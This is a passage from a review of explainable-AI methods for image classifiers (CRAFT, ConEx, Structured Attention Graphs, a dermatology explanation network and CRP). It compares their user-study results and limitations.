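Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, let software look for recurring patterns without assuming that each channel holds one concept. It takes many crops from images that the network assigned to a class, and records the network's internal activations for each crop in a table A. It then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones with no negative numbers:

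A ≈ U Wᵀ.

W contains the recurring patterns, and U records how much of each pattern every crop contains. For example, a crop of a chainsaw might be mostly "blade" with a little "vegetation". To measure a concept's importance, the software randomly reduces the amounts of all the concepts and watches the class score Y. The importance of concept i is

S_i = (average variance of Y when only concept i varies) / (total variance of Y).

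A concept that the classifier doesn't use gets an importance score of zero. Viewers see the most important concepts as groups of similar crops, along with a map of where each concept appears in the image.

In one example, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap did not explain the mistake. CRAFT found two influential concepts: dirt, which is common in pictures of the "shovel" class, and ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow.

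Fel and colleagues repeated the three prediction tasks of Colin and colleagues. These are the average shares of correct predictions over three rounds:

| Shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| ACE, an earlier concept method | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
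| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts with maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

With CRAFT, people predicted the husky classifier's decisions almost perfectly. Adding the maps to the concepts raised accuracy by about ten points, so location still mattered. For leaves, CRAFT beat SmoothGrad by only about one point. The figures for ordinary maps and for no explanation match those of the earlier study, so the researchers apparently did not randomly assign people between those groups and CRAFT.

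The most informative failure is on the foxes, where people with CRAFT did worse than people with no explanation. Colin and colleagues had suggested that maps don't help there because they highlight the same place for both species. If that were the whole problem, CRAFT should have helped, because it shows what the network saw in that place. Perhaps the two species share concepts as well as locations, or perhaps the network has no rule for foxes that people can learn from a few examples.

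Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, automate the naming too. A language model, GPT-4o, proposes visual features for a class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. Segmentation software looks for each feature in the photographs, and ConEx keeps the features that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. For each one, it calculates a direction in the network's internal activations:

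direction for k = average for segments showing k − average for segments showing other features.

The network presumably detects the feature wherever a photograph's activations point in that direction. ConEx multiplies the map of these locations by a relevance map, then weights each feature by the proportional drop in class probability when software hides it. If hiding the beak lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75.

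In the human test, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five options for the same class. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, another concept method. Guessing would give 20%. This shows that people can recognise ConEx's concepts more easily than those of the other two methods. No group saw plain maps or predictions alone, and participants did not have to predict or judge the classifier.

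ConEx's maps did well on deletion tests, so they mark pixels that the network depends on. But the method can name only features that the language model suggests. For a classifier that recognises wolves by snow, the language model would probably list typical wolf features such as ears and fur, and ConEx's filter favours features on the animal. Elisha and colleagues count the exclusion of spurious correlations as a strength, but it would be a serious weakness for someone looking for faults, because the classifier would still be using the snow.

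### Showing which combinations are enough

Naming regions doesn't show how they work together. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with Structured Attention Graphs, which show several small sets of regions and how the network's confidence changes when a region is missing. The software divides the image into 49 patches and searches for the smallest sets that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else is hidden. It selects up to three sets with little overlap, removes one patch at a time from each and displays the resulting confidence. The graph is laid out like a family tree, with the original sets at the top and the reduced versions below them.

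The graph shows whether the network needs both the beak and the wing to recognise a bird, or whether either is enough. If either is enough, the graph has two starting points, one showing the beak and the other the wing. If the network needs both, the graph has one starting point containing both, and confidence drops when either is removed.

For 80% of ImageNet photographs, a VGG network needed at most ten patches, about a fifth of the image. It is less clear how often a photograph has several alternative sets of patches. The paper reports an average of almost two non-overlapping sets per image, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, where 79% of images have only one set.

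Sixty engineering students, in three groups of 20, saw ten photographs, each in two versions with different parts hidden. They chose the version that the network would classify more confidently as the original class, first without an explanation and then with one. Students given the graphs answered 8.6 of the ten questions correctly on average, compared with 5.3 for those given Grad-CAM and 5.4 for those given I-GOS, another kind of map. Guessing would give 5. Only the students with graphs were more confident when right than when wrong.

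The comparison favours the graphs because the questions were about partly hidden images, and the graphs show the network's confidence for such images. Clicking on an answer also highlighted the related parts of the graph. The researchers tested simpler versions on 40 more students, and scores fell significantly without the clicking or without the graph's lower levels. Even without clicking, students did significantly better than with either map. The graphs help people answer "what if this part were hidden?" for one photograph, but the study did not test whether they help people predict the network's answers for new photographs.

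### Named features for dermatologists

The best evidence from specialists comes from Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They trained a network on images in which dermatologists had marked the features that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. For each new lesion, the network outputs a diagnosis, the name of a feature that supports it and an outline of where that feature appears.

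Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, with the network's diagnosis but no explanation. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions in the same order with both the diagnosis and the explanation. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a dermatologist identified correctly.

| Group | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and explanation | p-value |
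|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| Online (51) | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| On site (25) | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

The overall gain of 2.8 points is less than half a lesion per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The comparison is better controlled than in many studies because the dermatologists had the diagnosis both times. But the explanations always came second, so practice may have contributed to the gain, and no group did the task twice without explanations to measure that effect. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember medical images, which makes memory an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out practice.

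The dermatologists may also have followed the network more when they saw explanations. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with it 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The paper doesn't report their accuracy separately for cases the network got right and cases it got wrong, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped them catch its errors. No group saw ordinary heatmaps, so we also can't tell whether naming the feature helps more than a heatmap alone.

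A 2024 study by the same group found a smaller gain that was not significant. It showed participants every feature the network detected, including doubtful ones, and also asked them to rate their confidence and trust. The 2025 study showed only the most confident explanation, and its network was more accurate. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations in the 2024 study caused confusion.

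### Reading time and wrong names

Fuller explanations take longer to read. In the X-ray study, a map and a sentence together added 7.1 seconds per image, or about 12 minutes for 100 images, with no significant gain in overall accuracy. Students also needed more time with the attention graphs than with single maps. Explanations seem to add less time in dermatology. The dermatologists' eyes stopped about three more times per lesion when they had explanations, and each stop lasted about 0.3 seconds. If the 2.8-point gain is real, it justifies the extra time when a lesion might be melanoma.

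A wrong name is a bigger risk, because it can make an unreliable map more persuasive. Even the groups of crops that CRAFT produces are not always coherent. When people looked for the one crop among five that belonged to a different concept, 36 machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time and 37 laypeople 61%. Splitting concepts into narrower ones raised these rates to 75% and 67%, though only the laypeople's improvement was significant. Similar pictures can also mislead. In the dog-breed experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, examples of the predicted breed made people less accurate.

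The dermatology network names features that specialists recognise, but it produces the diagnosis and the named feature as separate outputs. It could correctly name a suspicious feature and still base the diagnosis on something else.

Some patterns have no single correct name. The researchers who developed CRP found a channel in a VGG-16 that responded to thin white writing and helped the network recognise safes, because many training pictures of safes had a watermark. The same channel responded to whiskers in pictures of pumas and to threads in pictures of spider webs, so "watermark" would be the wrong name for it in a picture of a puma.

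To find out how much the watermark mattered, the researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to it, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The channels had helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive. A developer can run this check without having to name any of the channels correctly.
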